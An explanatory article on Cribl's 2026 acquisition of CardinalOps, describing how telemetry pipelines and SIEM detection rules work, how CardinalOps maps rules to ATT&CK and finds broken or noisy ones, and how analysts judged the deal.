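# Cribl's acquisition of CardinalOps

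## The deal and the two companies

Cribl, a San Francisco software company, helps large organizations collect, route, store and search the records their computers produce. On 14 July 2026 it announced that it was acquiring CardinalOps, an Israeli startup whose software uses AI to find and repair gaps in the rules that detect cyberattacks. In its press release, Cribl (2026) described the purchase as an expansion into security operations and a path toward replacing the SIEM, the central system in which most security teams look for attacks. Clint Sharp, Cribl's co-founder and chief executive, said in the release that CardinalOps would be the foundation for "a complete, open alternative to the SIEM stack" that customers had outgrown.

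At least one large company, Repsol, already used both products. Javier García Quintela, who heads information security at the energy company, said in the release that CardinalOps strengthened detection across its platforms and that Cribl helped his teams manage and analyze the underlying data. The two products work at different points on a record's path from a computer to a security analyst.

### From a log entry to an alert

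Computers, networks and applications constantly record their own activity. These records, called telemetry, include logs (time-stamped entries about things that happened), metrics (measurements such as processor load), traces (the path of one request through several programs) and individual events such as a login. For example, if someone with administrator rights erases the security log on a Windows server, Windows records the erasure in the emptied log as event 1102, with the time, the machine and the account responsible. An intruder may have erased the log to hide earlier steps, or an administrator may have done it for routine housekeeping.

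A small program on the server picks up the entry and sends it on. Software Analyst's *From Pipeline to Platform* explains that in the design that made Splunk a leading SIEM vendor, such a program on every machine streams raw entries to central servers. These servers index the entries, building lookup structures that let analysts search the whole store quickly.

A telemetry pipeline sits between the machine and the SIEM. It can drop unused fields from a log entry, convert the entry to a standard format, add details such as the server's owner, and route it to a destination. Event 1102, which records a log erasure, is rare and worth attention, so a well-configured pipeline sends it to the SIEM. Routine records of permitted network connections, which may arrive by the million, can go to cheaper storage.

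A security information and event management (SIEM) system gathers security telemetry, runs detection rules on it and supports investigation. A detection rule is a stored query or condition. The rule for this case might match any log entry where the event number is 1102 and the account is not on the list of those allowed to clear logs. When an entry matches, the SIEM alerts the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them.

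The analyst who opens the alert will want more than one record. Cribl's *How I think about detection in the pipeline* explains that a rule can detect something in a single event, but an alert worth acting on usually requires correlation, which means joining that event with others. The analyst may need to check whether the same account logged in a few minutes earlier from an unfamiliar address, or whether the server's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches laptops and servers for signs of attack, reported a strange program. The analyst may have little time to do this. The same post cites the security company CrowdStrike's figure of 29 minutes for the average "breakout time", the time criminal intruders take to move on from the first machine they enter.

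Security teams also want to know which kinds of attack their rules could catch. They compare their rules with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers have used in practice, maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE. Clearing Windows event logs is one of these techniques, so a team with the rule above can count it as covered. A team's detection coverage is the share of ATT&CK techniques for which it has at least one rule, whether or not that rule works.

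Rules do stop working, often without anyone noticing. If an engineer changes the pipeline so that the field "EventID" arrives in the SIEM as "event_id", the rule for event 1102 may keep running every few minutes but never match anything again. Other rules raise many alerts on harmless activity. Writing, testing, repairing and retiring rules is called detection engineering. The SANS Institute (2023), a security training organization, treats it as a discipline of its own, guided by intelligence about real threats. CardinalOps's software automates parts of this work. In a brief of 23 July on the combined products, Cribl (2026) placed the software on top of the SIEM and EDR tools that a customer already has, so it does not replace the SIEM.

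### Cribl

Clint Sharp, Dritan Bitincka and Ledion Bitincka founded Cribl in 2018. All three had worked at Splunk. According to *Cribl* (Raghuram, 2025), Sharp was head of product for Splunk's cloud service and the other two were architects. They spent 18 months and some of their own money on other ideas before they settled on the pipeline, a response to the size of Splunk's bills.

Splunk charged by the gigabyte of data it took in. This pricing suited companies while they kept modest logs on their own machines, but cloud services and remote work multiplied the volume. Software Analyst says a license for 600 gigabytes a day easily costs more than a million dollars a year. Cribl's first product, LogStream, reduced the data before it reached Splunk. The size of the reduction depends on the data. A large German conglomerate told Software Analyst that it cut 5 to 7 terabytes a day to 500 to 600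 gigabytes, a reduction of about 90%. Raghuram reports a 41% reduction for the EDR data of the retailer Sally Beauty, and more than 25% in general. These figures don't show whether any of the discarded data would have helped to catch an intruder.

Splunk sued Cribl in October 2022, alleging that Cribl had built its business on stolen intellectual property, which Cribl denied. In April 2024 a California jury found that Cribl had infringed Splunk's copyright and awarded Splunk one dollar in damages. By then the networking company Cisco had bought Splunk for $28 billion.

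LogStream became Cribl Stream, which is still the core of the business, and Cribl later added three other main products. Cribl Edge collects and processes telemetry on the machine that produces it. Cribl Lake, launched in April 2024, stores large volumes of data cheaply without requiring users to define its structure in advance. Stream can send a full copy of the raw data to Lake and only a filtered selection to the SIEM, and engineers can replay the stored copy later if they need it for an investigation. Cribl Search queries data where it is already stored, including in a customer's own cloud storage, without first copying it into another system.

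With these four, Cribl could collect, move, store and search security data, but it largely lacked expertise in the rules that turn such data into alerts. TechTarget's *Cribl buys CardinalOps for detection engineering, edges into SecOps* calls the purchase Cribl's first step beyond routing and managing data. "We needed to bring that DNA into the company," Sharp told TechTarget, adding that customers were pulling Cribl toward a fuller range of security products.

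The press release on Cribl's website now ends with a company profile that mentions Cribl's own SIEM. That profile was added after July, so it can mislead anyone who looks up the announcement today. The day after the announcement, Cribl's *What the CardinalOps acquisition means for you* (2026) ended with an older profile, which described a platform to manage and analyze telemetry but mentioned no Cribl SIEM.

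Cribl is financially much larger than CardinalOps. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, passed $100 million in October 2023. Cribl (2025) reported more than $200 million, up by over 70% in a year, and Cribl (2026) reported in February 2026 that the figure had passed $300 million during 2025. Growth in the latest fiscal year was above 40%, a slower rate than before, as is usual when a company gets bigger. Cribl had more than 1,000 employees by January 2026, and its customers included about half of the Fortune 100. In August 2024 investors put in $319 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

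Sharp has long said that he wants to take the company public. Raghuram records that in January 2025 Sharp saw "no destination other than the public markets" and thought going public was at least two years away. In February 2026 he told Axios (2026) that Cribl planned a secondary offering later in the year. In a private company, this normally means that employees and early investors sell shares they already hold, and it is not an initial public offering (IPO). By then Mike Kourey, who had led five companies through IPOs, had joined Cribl's board as audit chair. CRN's *Cribl Acquires CardinalOps In Move To Expand Into Security Operations* reports that Cribl is widely expected to hold an IPO "at some point over the next few years", and other public evidence is hardly more precise. A company planning to go public has an obvious interest in a second market to grow into, although Cribl did not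 give this as a reason for the deal.

### CardinalOps

Michael Mumcuoglu and Yair Manor, who knew each other from the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200, founded CardinalOps in early 2020. Mumcuoglu told Orbach (2021), in *Israel's CardinalOps completes $6.5 million seed round*, that they took their product to RSA, a big security conference in California, just before the pandemic ended such trips. He also said they then spent the year winning over their first corporate partners by video call.

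They started from the view that companies already own plenty of good security software but configure it badly. According to Orbach, a sizable organization has between 80 and 120 security products, and most attacks follow well-known routes that somebody failed to close. Often a tool that could have caught the attack was in place but failed because of a configuration error. Mumcuoglu, the chief executive, made the same case when the company raised its next round, saying that many severe attacks succeed because companies do not use their products effectively (Calcalist, *CardinalOps secures $17.5 million Series A to map cyber threats*). The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells help with configuration.

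Both founders had sold companies before. Mumcuoglu co-founded LightCyber, which looked for attackers by their behavior on a network. Palo Alto Networks, a large US security company, bought it in 2017, according to SC Media's *Michael Mumcuoglu*. Orbach puts the price at $120 million. Manor co-founded Netonomy, a startup that secured internet-connected devices. Allot, an Israeli network company, bought it in 2018, according to Dark Reading's *Yair Manor*.

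Cribl's release lists a different second buyer, with Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft as the acquirers of the founders' previous companies. So does the French version of 20 July, Begeek's *Cribl acquiert CardinalOps pour étendre sa plateforme d'IA aux opérations de sécurité* (2026). It is unclear which company Microsoft is said to have bought. Neither founder's biography mentions such a sale, though SC Media credits Mumcuoglu with three startups and names only LightCyber and CardinalOps. Calcalist had earlier printed a longer list of buyers, including HP, IBM Security and Microsoft Security, in an article that also introduced a new marketing chief from CyberX, an Israeli company that Microsoft did buy. The claim in the release may come from that list. The sales of LightCyber and Netonomy are well documented, but the sale to Microsoft should be treated as the companies' own unexplained statement.

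CardinalOps raised $6.5 million in a seed round in January 2021, led by Glilot Capital and Battery Ventures, and then $17.5 million in a Series A round led by Viola Ventures. Calcalist's *Cribl acquires Israeli cyber startup CardinalOps for around $100 million* put total funding at about $40 million at the time of the deal. Startupim's business directory entry, *CardinalOps*, gives $24 million, which is the sum of the first two rounds, but it also lists a third round in June 2024, led by IN Venture. The directory's total therefore probably omits the third round, and Calcalist's is the better figure. It would imply a third round of roughly $16 million.

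CardinalOps had 15 employees in January 2021, 22 at its Series A and about 25 when Cribl bought it, most of them in Israel.

### What is known about the terms

The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cribl buys AI-native threat detection engineering startup CardinalOps* (2026) and CRN. Cribl's law firm, Paul Hastings (2026), also gave no figure when it announced its role in the deal. The only published figure is Calcalist's estimate of around $100 million, which is given without a source. Glilot Capital, an early investor in CardinalOps, had reason to know the real price and repeated Calcalist's headline on its own website, but this does not confirm the estimate. It is also unknown how the price was split between cash and Cribl shares, or whether part of it depends on the founders staying.

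Calcalist reports that CardinalOps has about 25 employees and that they will join Cribl. TechTarget, which interviewed Sharp, reports that "some 20 security engineers" will join, along with the company's intellectual property. The smaller number may exclude sales and administrative staff.

Cribl also promised to open an office in Tel Aviv to recruit from Israel's large pool of security specialists. CardinalOps already had an office there, so at first the promise only means keeping the existing team in the city. The release included no headcount or date for any expansion.

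The deal probably closed in July 2026, perhaps on the day it was announced, as small private acquisitions often do. Cribl published no closing date and issued no press release about a completion between 14 July and 17 November 2026. The best evidence is a notice about another Cribl purchase, dated 19 August, in which the law firm Paul Hastings (2026) referred to the "acquisition of CardinalOps in July". Cribl's announcement used "acquires" in the headline and "is acquiring" in the text, and Sharp also used "is acquiring" in his post of the same day, Cribl's *A New Way to SIEM* (2026). The trade press was also inconsistent. DBTA's *Cribl to Acquire CardinalOps, Officially Entering the Security Market* put the purchase in the future, and SiliconANGLE put it in the past. Smith's *Cribl Set to Acquire CardinalOps* (2026) described a coming deal in its headline, but its text said that Cribl "has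 recently acquired" the company.

It is harder to judge whether Cribl paid a high price. Acquisitions are usually compared by revenue multiple, which is the price divided by the seller's annual revenue. Raghuram calculates a multiple of 17.5 for Cribl itself, based on a $3.5 billion valuation and $200 million of recurring revenue. The multiple for CardinalOps is unknown because the $100 million price is an unsourced estimate and neither the companies nor the press reported its revenue. If CardinalOps had annual sales of $5 million, $100 million would be 20 times revenue, which is expensive. With sales of $20 million, it would be five times revenue, which is cheap compared with Cribl's own valuation. Both sales figures are hypothetical, and no public information favors either.

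If Calcalist's numbers are right, the $100 million price is two and a half times what investors had put into CardinalOps, or about $4 million per employee. It is also just under 3% of Cribl's 2024 valuation, which makes this a modest purchase for Cribl of a specialized team and its software.

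## How CardinalOps finds missing and broken detection rules

An intruder who wants to get into an employee's account may try hundreds of passwords, and each wrong guess leaves a failed-login record. A simple detection rule against this attack counts the records for each account:

```
every 5 minutes:
    take the failed-login records from the last 10 minutes
    keep those that have a value in "user"
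    count them for each user
    if any user has 20 or more, raise an alert
```

A large company may have hundreds of rules like this one. Some came with the SIEM, and the company's engineers wrote others years ago. CardinalOps's software determines what each rule can catch and whether it still works, then looks for attacks that no rule covers.

### Connecting to the SIEM

The software is a cloud service that connects to the SIEM through an API, which lets it read the SIEM's settings and run queries. According to CardinalOps' *The State of SIEM Detection Risk* (2022), setup usually takes less than an hour. The customer can start with read-only credentials, which are enough for a first health check, and grant write access later so that the software can install rules itself. However, anyone who stole credentials with write access could switch off the customer's rules.

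In September 2022, CardinalOps extended the service to EDR products, including Microsoft Defender for Endpoint and VMware Carbon Black (CardinalOps, 2022). EDR software has its own detection rules, so it may still raise an alert for an attack that no SIEM rule covers.

The service collects detection rules from the SIEM, along with information about the data sources that feed them. CardinalOps said in 2022 that it never needs the log data. The service sends a query, the SIEM runs it, and the raw events stay where they are. But the service also analyzes alerts, which often contain account or machine names that a customer might consider sensitive. CardinalOps has since added language models to the product, but it has not disclosed which ones or whether it sends customers' rules to an outside AI provider.

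### Assigning each rule to a technique

The software next assigns each rule to one or more ATT&CK techniques. The password rule belongs under Brute Force, a technique that ATT&CK divides into several sub-techniques. The rule catches password guessing, where an intruder tries many passwords on one account. It misses password spraying, where an intruder tries one common password on hundreds of accounts, because no single account reaches 20 failures. If an engineer labels the rule only "Brute Force", the label is correct, but the coverage map will overstate the protection. *Mapping Detection Rules to MITRE ATT&CK* (2025), a practitioner's guide from lopes.id, attributes the difficulty of mapping to the large number of techniques and to "inherent subjectivity".

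Most teams map their detection rules by hand. In a survey by SANS (2023), which CardinalOps sponsored, 97.5% of respondents described their mapping as manual. CardinalOps's slides in the same presentation gave 78%, so the exact share is uncertain. Unmapped rules can be overlooked. Elastic, a SIEM vendor, tells customers that its coverage page leaves out custom rules without a mapping.

CardinalOps has described its automatic method only briefly, and the description has changed over time. According to the software review site TrustRadius, the mapping engine checks which log sources a rule reads and uses clustering, which groups items by similarity, to compare the rule with others in a proprietary database. For example, a new rule that counts failed logins would be grouped with other failed-login rules and could get the same label. The product's listing in CrowdStrike's marketplace also mentions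 machine learning and "feature extraction", turning each rule into a set of properties that a program can compare.

CardinalOps launched a set of AI features called Cardinal AI at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 (Enterprise Security Tech, 2025). The launch announcement, CIO Influence's *CardinalOps Launches Cardinal AI for Agentic Exposure Management*, lists large language models for ATT&CK mapping. A language model can analyze a rule's logic, so it might detect that the password rule counts failures per user and therefore misses spraying. CardinalOps has not disclosed whether the language model replaced the clustering or works alongside it, or how often the model's labels match human experts' labels.

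Researchers outside the company have worked on the same task. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) proposes a language-model method and says that earlier machine-learning tools mainly labeled free text such as threat reports. Detection rules are structured more like code, so tools that work well on reports may not work as well on rules.

### Listing the gaps

Once every rule has a label, the software draws the ATT&CK catalogue as a heat map and colors each technique by the health of its rules. Techniques without a rule show up as gaps. The software also compares the map with the telemetry the SIEM receives. If the records needed to spot a technique already arrive, the team only has to add a rule. Otherwise, it first has to collect a new kind of log.

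Other tools make this comparison too. Splunk's Security Essentials app shows the techniques that active rules cover in one view and those that the available data could support in another. In Splunk's example, six active rules cover 2% of the ATT&CK matrix.

The comparison requires a list of the logs each technique needs. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has published a way to build one for techniques that are hard to tell apart from normal activity. Its researchers start from the technique's ATT&CK page, note the general kinds of data it mentions, and look up specific log sources that supply them. They look for the smallest set of sources and fields that still supports a good rule. For password guessing on Windows, this method would select event 4625, which records a failed login, and the field with the account name.

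CardinalOps recommends new log sources to customers but has not published its own list of which logs support which attack techniques. If the list counts loosely related logs as sufficient, many techniques will seem to lack only a rule when the logs actually lack a field the rule would need.

Few teams could fill every gap, so CardinalOps lets customers rank gaps by platform, threat severity, recent attacks, or the techniques of a particular group, such as the Russian state hackers known as APT28. Users can also upload a report about a new threat. According to CybersecTools' *CardinalOps Threat-Informed Detection Engineering*, a language model extracts the attackers' techniques from the report, and the software matches them to the customer's gaps.

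The software also measures how widely a team's rules for one technique are spread across its systems. Phil Neray, then a vice president at CardinalOps, explained the idea in SecurityWeek's *CardinalOps Extends MITRE ATT&CK-based Detection Posture Management*. Five rules that all read data from endpoints (laptops and servers) cover one layer, while five rules spread over endpoints, network, cloud, email and identity systems cover five, a difference that a simple count of rules would miss. A company that watches for password guessing on Windows but not on its cloud email has only partly covered that technique.

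### Checking whether a rule can still fire

Suppose the supplier of the company's login system releases an update that renames the field "user" to "account_name". The same failed login now produces a slightly different record:

```
before:  event=login_failed  user=mlopez          address=10.4.7.22
after:   event=login_failed  account_name=mlopez  address=10.4.7.22
```

The password rule keeps only records with a value in "user", so it now discards all of them. An intruder can try 500 passwords on the account "mlopez", and the rule's count stays at zero. The rule raises no error, because finding nothing is a normal result. Axoflow, which also sells pipeline software, points out that most SIEMs skip a field they can't extract. The logs keep arriving in the usual volume, so the team's dashboards look healthy.

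The lack of alerts doesn't expose the fault either, since a working rule may stay silent for months if nobody attacks. A health check has to look at the data instead. It can take the field names from the rule and ask the SIEM how many recent records contain them. With invented numbers, the answer might look like this:

| | Week before the update | Week after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failed-login records | 52,000 | 51,000 |
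| Records with "user" | 52,000 | 0 |
| Records with "account_name" | 0 | 51,000 |
| Alerts from the rule | 2 | 0 |

The number of records has hardly changed, but "user" vanished when "account_name" appeared. This check needs only counting, not AI. It would also catch an update that had reached only half of the servers. In that case the rule would still fire sometimes, so a check that only looked for recent alerts would miss the problem.

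CardinalOps has described its checks only in outline. The CrowdStrike listing mentions "specialized analytics" that test whether each rule has what it needs to run. According to CybersecTools, they look for missing log events, parsing problems, changes in log structure, and errors in rule logic. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reports that in CardinalOps's 2025 data, 13% of rules on average could never fire, partly because of missing fields and misconfigured sources.

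Logic errors are harder to find by counting fields. If an engineer types 2,000 instead of 20 as the threshold in the password rule, every field is present and the rule could fire, but it almost never will. Software can flag the number as unusual, but only someone who knows the rule's purpose can tell that it is wrong. CardinalOps has not published how many broken rules its checks miss or how many working ones they flag by mistake.

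In a 2026 article for SANS, a detection specialist who doesn't sell this software also described teams with blind spots they don't know about, who write rules for logs that lack the right fields or never revisit old rules.

The software also looks for noisy rules. If an automated backup job keeps trying to log in with an expired password, it will set off the password rule all day. CybersecTools says the software uses statistics and AI-assisted pattern recognition to find such repeated causes and recommend exclusions. By May 2026 CardinalOps was also promoting AI agents that learn from what happened to earlier alerts, according to the webinar notice *Detection Engineering for the AI Era* (2026). In this example, an agent might propose that the rule ignore the backup account, which would quiet the rule but also hide an intruder guessing that account's password. Raising the threshold for that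 account or renewing its password would be safer.

### Repairing the rule

One way to repair the password rule is to edit it so that it reads the new field:

```
every 5 minutes:
    take the failed-login records from the last 10 minutes
    keep those that have a value in "account_name"
    count them for each account_name
    if any account_name has 20 or more, raise an alert
```

To propose this edit, the software has to work out that "account_name" now holds what "user" used to hold. The match is obvious in this example but often isn't in practice. A Windows record of a failed login names two accounts, the account that requested the login and the account that failed to log in. If the software picks the wrong one, the rule will run without errors but count the wrong thing.

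CardinalOps therefore lets customers test a change on past data before they install it. In this case, records from before the update still have the old field name, so the edited rule will find nothing in them. The team has to test it on records from after the update or write a rule that accepts both names.

The software proposes new rules in much the same way, by taking a suitable rule from its database and adapting the field names, thresholds and exclusions to the customer's systems. CybersecTools credits these rules to expert security researchers, while the 2026 webinar notice describes AI agents that generate new detections. CardinalOps has not disclosed how many of its rules AI writes, or whether a researcher reviews those before customers see them.

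Someone at the customer then decides whether to make the change. In 2022 CardinalOps described a process where an engineer reviews a proposed rule or repair, tests it and installs it with one click. Teams that keep their rules in a version-control system can send the change through their usual code review instead. Mumcuoglu, the chief executive, told Security Current that the engineer only has to check the findings and "give us the green light". When CardinalOps announced Cardinal AI in 2025, it also left the final decision to a person, at least for Wingman, a chat assistant that recommends ways to reduce the risk from known software flaws.

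Customers don't accept every recommendation. Repsol received 179 in three months and fixed 125 rules, according to Security Current. Some of the remaining 54 may have been wrong for Repsol, and others may have been waiting for an engineer. A New York law firm added or repaired more than 475 rules, apparently over two years, according to CardinalOps's slides for SANS. That is about five a week, few enough for someone to read each one properly.

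Cribl's more recent language leaves the role of this approval less clear. In its brief of 23 July 2026, Cribl wrote that AI workflows "autonomously find and fix" broken and noisy rules, but did not say whether the software only prepares repairs or also installs them without asking. If it installs them, a bad exclusion could remove protection before anyone has looked at it.

### Restoring the field in the pipeline

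The other repair leaves the rule alone and restores the old field name before the record reaches the SIEM. If the login records pass through Cribl Stream, an engineer can add a step there:

```
if the record comes from the login system and has "account_name":
    copy its value into "user"
```

This step repairs every rule, dashboard and saved search that reads "user". If thirty rules read the field, the other method would take thirty edits, and more if the company runs two SIEMs. Copying the value is better than renaming the field back, because an engineer may already have edited some rules to read "account_name", and renaming would break those rules.

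The step only affects records that arrive after the engineer adds it. If two weeks passed before anyone noticed the fault, the SIEM still holds two weeks of records without a "user" field, and an intruder may have been guessing passwords during that time. The team can search those records using the field's new name. If the team stored a full copy in Cribl Lake, it can also replay the records through the corrected pipeline.

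Sometimes the pipeline causes the fault. Datadog, which sells a SIEM, warns Cribl users about a setting that determines which of Datadog's detection rules apply to a log. If its value is wrong, the logs can arrive but the rules meant for them don't run.

Before the deal, CardinalOps could find the missing field and write a repaired rule into the SIEM. It could also report that the SIEM was parsing a type of log incorrectly, or recommend a new log source, but someone else had to change the pipeline. Cribl had an AI tool for that job, Copilot Editor, which APMdigest says builds pipelines and fills in fields that are important for threat detection. CardinalOps adds knowledge of which fields each customer's rules use.

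Cribl presented this connection as the main technical reason for the purchase. Its 15 July post described a "tighter feedback loop" in which analyzing the rules can reveal missing log sources, events or fields. In the example, CardinalOps would report that thirty rules need "user", an engineer would add the copying step in Stream, and CardinalOps would check the rules again. The same process could change what a company collects. An engineer who had set the pipeline to drop a field to save money might learn that a new rule needs it, and restore it.

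Much of this was still planned in July 2026. The Cribl press release described the integration in the future tense, and the post a day later said work was under way. The brief of 23 July told customers they could use CardinalOps' findings to tune their pipelines, which suggests that a person still had to transfer the information between the two products.

Cribl (2026) announced its first detection engineering features after the deal on 3 August. They map rules to ATT&CK, show gaps, find broken and noisy rules, and use AI to help maintain them. CardinalOps did all of this before the deal. Cribl also announced simple detections that run inside the pipeline, but not automatic repair of a pipeline when a rule loses a field.

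### Logs that no rule reads

CardinalOps also lists log sources that the SIEM takes in but no rule uses. These logs can add to the SIEM bill without producing any alerts. In the brief, Cribl proposed using this information to reduce SIEM costs by filtering out unnecessary and redundant logs. A company could send those logs to cheaper storage, such as Cribl Lake, or stop keeping them.

A log that no rule reads may still be essential in an investigation. Suppose the repaired password rule raises an alert for "mlopez", and the failed logins came from the internal address 10.4.7.22. Office networks often assign such addresses to laptops for a few hours or days, so the analyst needs the log that records which machine had the address when the logins failed. Few teams would write a rule for this log, because assigning an address is not suspicious. If the company has deleted the log, the analyst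 may know which account is under attack but not which machine to disconnect.

Logs can also go unused because the team has neglected them. In its 2022 report, CardinalOps found that 75% of organizations that sent identity logs to their SIEM did not use them in any rule. These logs record logins and changes to accounts, so they are among the most useful for catching an intruder. The company wrote that customers could respond to an unused log either by cutting costs or by writing new rules for it. A team under pressure to save money may choose to cut costs even when new rules would protect it better.

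A broken rule can also make the list misleading. If only the password rule reads the login records, and the software doesn't count broken rules, those records will appear unused. If a team moved them out of the SIEM and then repaired the rule, it would have no data to search. It is therefore safer to repair broken rules before deciding about storage.

Moving a log to cheaper storage is much less risky than deleting it. Cribl's brief recommends Lake and Search for long-term data that teams need for testing and investigations. In August, Cribl said that complex detections and threat hunting, the search for intruders whom no rule has caught, still need the full history. But the stored copy has to be complete. If the pipeline removes the address field before writing the record to Lake, the analyst can't recover that field later. The company also has to keep the copy long enough, since investigators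 may only learn of a break-in months after it began.

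## Two readings of the deal: a replacement for the SIEM or a layer on top of it

A company that runs both Cribl and CardinalOps can keep its SIEM and use them to supply it with better data and rules, or it can gradually move its data and rules elsewhere until it no longer needs the SIEM. In July 2026, Cribl offered the combination as an improvement to a customer's existing SIEM and promised that it would grow into a replacement. Analysts who commented that month found the improvement plausible but listed several parts that a replacement would still need.

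### Cribl's argument

Cribl starts from the claim that telemetry grows faster than the budgets that pay for it. Sharp wrote in Cribl's announcement post that security teams had spent years buying more data, tools and rules on the promise of better protection, but many had ended up with higher costs and more complexity. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's SIEM budget just covers its 1,000 gigabytes of logs a day. The logs grow by 30% a year, the budget grows by 5%, and the price per gigabyte stays the same. After three years, the company produces about 2,200 gigabytes a day but can pay for only about 1,160, just over half. In its brief of 23 July, Cribl described the choice as paying ever more to store everything or taking in less and living with blind spots. It gave no figures for either growth rate, and falling SIEM prices would narrow the gap.

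Cribl's second complaint is that a traditional SIEM charges customers to take in and index data before anyone has used it. In the password example, a rule checks the failed-login records every five minutes, while an analyst might open the log of network addresses twice a month. A SIEM that charges by volume would charge the same per gigabyte for both.

Cribl also argued that all this spending leaves teams unable to say which attacks they would detect. Alexandra Gates, who leads product marketing at the company, wrote in Cribl's post of 15 July that teams not only had too much data but also did not know whether it produced effective detections. She cited CardinalOps research in which SIEMs had rules for only about 21% of ATT&CK techniques. This argument explains why Cribl wanted CardinalOps, since moving logs to a cheaper store does not close the gaps in a company's detection rules.

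Cribl concludes that a company should leave its data wherever storage is cheapest and run detection and other applications on top of it, which its press release called a federated model. The failed-login records would go to a fast store, because a rule reads them constantly, and the address log to cheap cloud storage. When the rule raises an alert for the account "mlopez", the analyst searches both places without first copying the address log into the SIEM.

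In an August release from Cribl, Chris DePuy of the research firm 650 Group described the SIEM in this design as "one app among others". Andrew Braunberg of Omdia, another research firm, praised the same layered approach in a separate Cribl release that month. Cribl chose both men's comments for its own publicity.

Sharp added a prediction about AI agents, telling TechTarget that customers will want somewhere to put petabytes of telemetry (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), but "they don't necessarily want the user experience a vendor designed for them." Much of a SIEM is screens for people, such as search pages, dashboards and alert queues. If a customer's own agent runs the searches and writes up the results, those screens become less valuable, and the customer cares more about what the data store costs and whether an outside program can query it.

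Others in the industry share part of this view. Venture in Security's *AI might be killing traditional SIEMs* argues that agents can work with data wherever it is stored. An agent investigating a cloud alert can fetch the relevant logs directly from Amazon or Google, so the company has less reason to copy them into a SIEM that charges by volume. The essay's author, who has invested in some companies in these markets, does not expect centralized data to disappear.

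Mumcuoglu made the boldest promise about price. He said in the release that many security teams have good data and powerful tools but no real confidence that they are protected, and that he and Cribl would build a system "where customers pay for better protection, not more data volume." But Cribl charges by data volume, according to TechTarget, and in the same article Sharp offered "double the data for the dollar", which would lower the price but keep the pricing model. To charge for protection, Cribl and its customers would have to agree on how to measure it, and neither Mumcuoglu nor Sharp proposed a way.

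In the release, Repsol's security chief Javier García Quintela also said that improving detection coverage while controlling cost was critical to how his company justifies security spending to its board. This is a believable reason to buy CardinalOps, since a map of covered techniques is easier to show a board than a list of rules. But the statement comes from Cribl's own announcement and includes no figures for cost or risk. It also supports the layer reading at least as well as the replacement reading, since García Quintela did not say that Repsol had dropped a SIEM or planned to.

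### The parts that analysts found missing

Michelle Abraham, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, told TechTarget that Cribl's biggest gaps were threat intelligence and threat-hunting workflows. Threat intelligence is information about current attackers, such as the internet addresses they use. If the wrong passwords for "mlopez" had come from an outside address that researchers linked to a ransomware gang last week, a SIEM with that information could have moved the alert to the top of the queue. Many SIEM vendors have their own teams to gather threat intelligence and also accept it from outside providers.

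Abraham gave Cribl partial credit for threat hunting, because a skilled analyst can already look for intruders by querying data in Cribl Search. A hunting workflow would also suggest where to look, carry results from one search to the next and record what the analyst ruled out.

Sean Sosnowski, a research director at Software Analyst Cyber Research, wrote to TechTarget with a longer list of areas where established SIEMs were stronger, including analytics, investigation, case management, detection content, alert handling and the tools analysts work in. Most of these matter after a rule has fired. Someone has to take charge of the "mlopez" alert, gather the evidence, decide whether to disable the account and record the decision for the next shift. CardinalOps can make the alert more reliable but does little for the work that follows. The acquisition does narrow the gap in detection content,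 because CardinalOps brings a database of ready-made rules.

Sosnowski still thought the deal made sense because security teams had begun to ask whether the way they store and route data improves their detection coverage, and CardinalOps could help answer that. He expected Cribl to serve in the near term as a "vendor-neutral layer" that helps companies decide which telemetry matters, where to send it and how it supports detection in the tools they already own.

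Abraham and Sosnowski commented in the week of the announcement, before Cribl had released anything built on CardinalOps. Their lists describe what Cribl lacked in July, but are weaker evidence of how fast it could fill those gaps.

### Building tools or buying them

If Sharp is right about agents, some of the missing parts matter less, because customers could build them. He told TechTarget that Cribl would give customers the same output as a SIEM, and that they could build their own "experiences" on the platform. A bank, for example, might write an agent that takes each password alert, checks the account's recent logins, finds the laptop and drafts a report in the bank's own format.

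Abraham, who had seen this approach before, said it often works well for early adopters with the expertise to build their own tools, but many organizations struggle to keep those tools better than what they could buy. Two years later, they find that their system has fallen behind the market. The bank's engineers would have to update their agent whenever a log format or an AI model changes, while a SIEM vendor can spread the cost of improving its product over thousands of customers. Abraham expected many companies to gradually return to buying from a vendor as their security operations matured.

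Her warning is based on experience from when people wrote most such tools by hand. AI that writes and repairs code makes an in-house tool cheaper to maintain, so the two-year pattern may not hold. But vendors can use the same AI, and Abraham pointed out that established SIEMs also let customers work through AI agents. A company can therefore use its own agent without leaving its SIEM.

Sharp's description of his customers also weakens his argument a little. In the same interview, he contrasted Cribl with general data platforms such as Snowflake and Databricks, and said that Cribl's buyers "don't have time to write ETL jobs", the programs that extract data, reshape it and load it into a database. Teams that busy may not have time to build and maintain their own investigation tools either. Sharp could reply that Cribl handles the data so that customers have time for the tools, and that agents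 will do much of the building. He also wrote in his post that customers want "solutions, not platforms", which suggests that Cribl expects to sell finished applications as well.

Whether Cribl replaces the SIEM or adds a layer on top of it probably depends largely on the customer's size. Anton Chuvakin argued in *Decoupled SIEM* that only a very small number of huge organizations with many engineers have succeeded in assembling a SIEM from separate parts. Cribl has many Fortune 100 customers, so it knows more of these organizations than most vendors do. To replace SIEMs more widely, it would also have to win over companies with five security analysts and no programmers.

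### The established vendors' case for one system

Chuvakin works for Google Cloud, which sells a SIEM, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He argued that a single-vendor system is faster and easier to manage and support than one assembled from parts, and that the customer knows whom to blame when it breaks. He also wrote that federated search fails many compliance tests. His most practical objection was that an AI agent can't fetch logs that nobody saved. If the network team keeps its address log for only seven days and the analyst opens the "mlopez" case on the tenth day, a federated search won't find the address records from the day of the incident.

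Cribl Lake could prevent this if the company had sent the address log there. But the company would then be copying data into a central store again, although a cheaper one.

Chuvakin predicted that the typical SIEM of 2027 would be centralized, with perhaps 10% federated. In *SIEM Is Not Dead. It Just Stopped Moving Fast Enough* (Security Boulevard, 2026), Raffael Marty also expected a mixture but thought the right balance depended on how people use the data. Some high-volume records, such as the low-level activity of every laptop, can stay near their source until someone needs them, but records that analysts must compare with logins, email and firewall traffic are more useful in one place. Cribl also wants some data in a fast store, so the practical disagreement is over how much data belongs there and which company's software should hold it.

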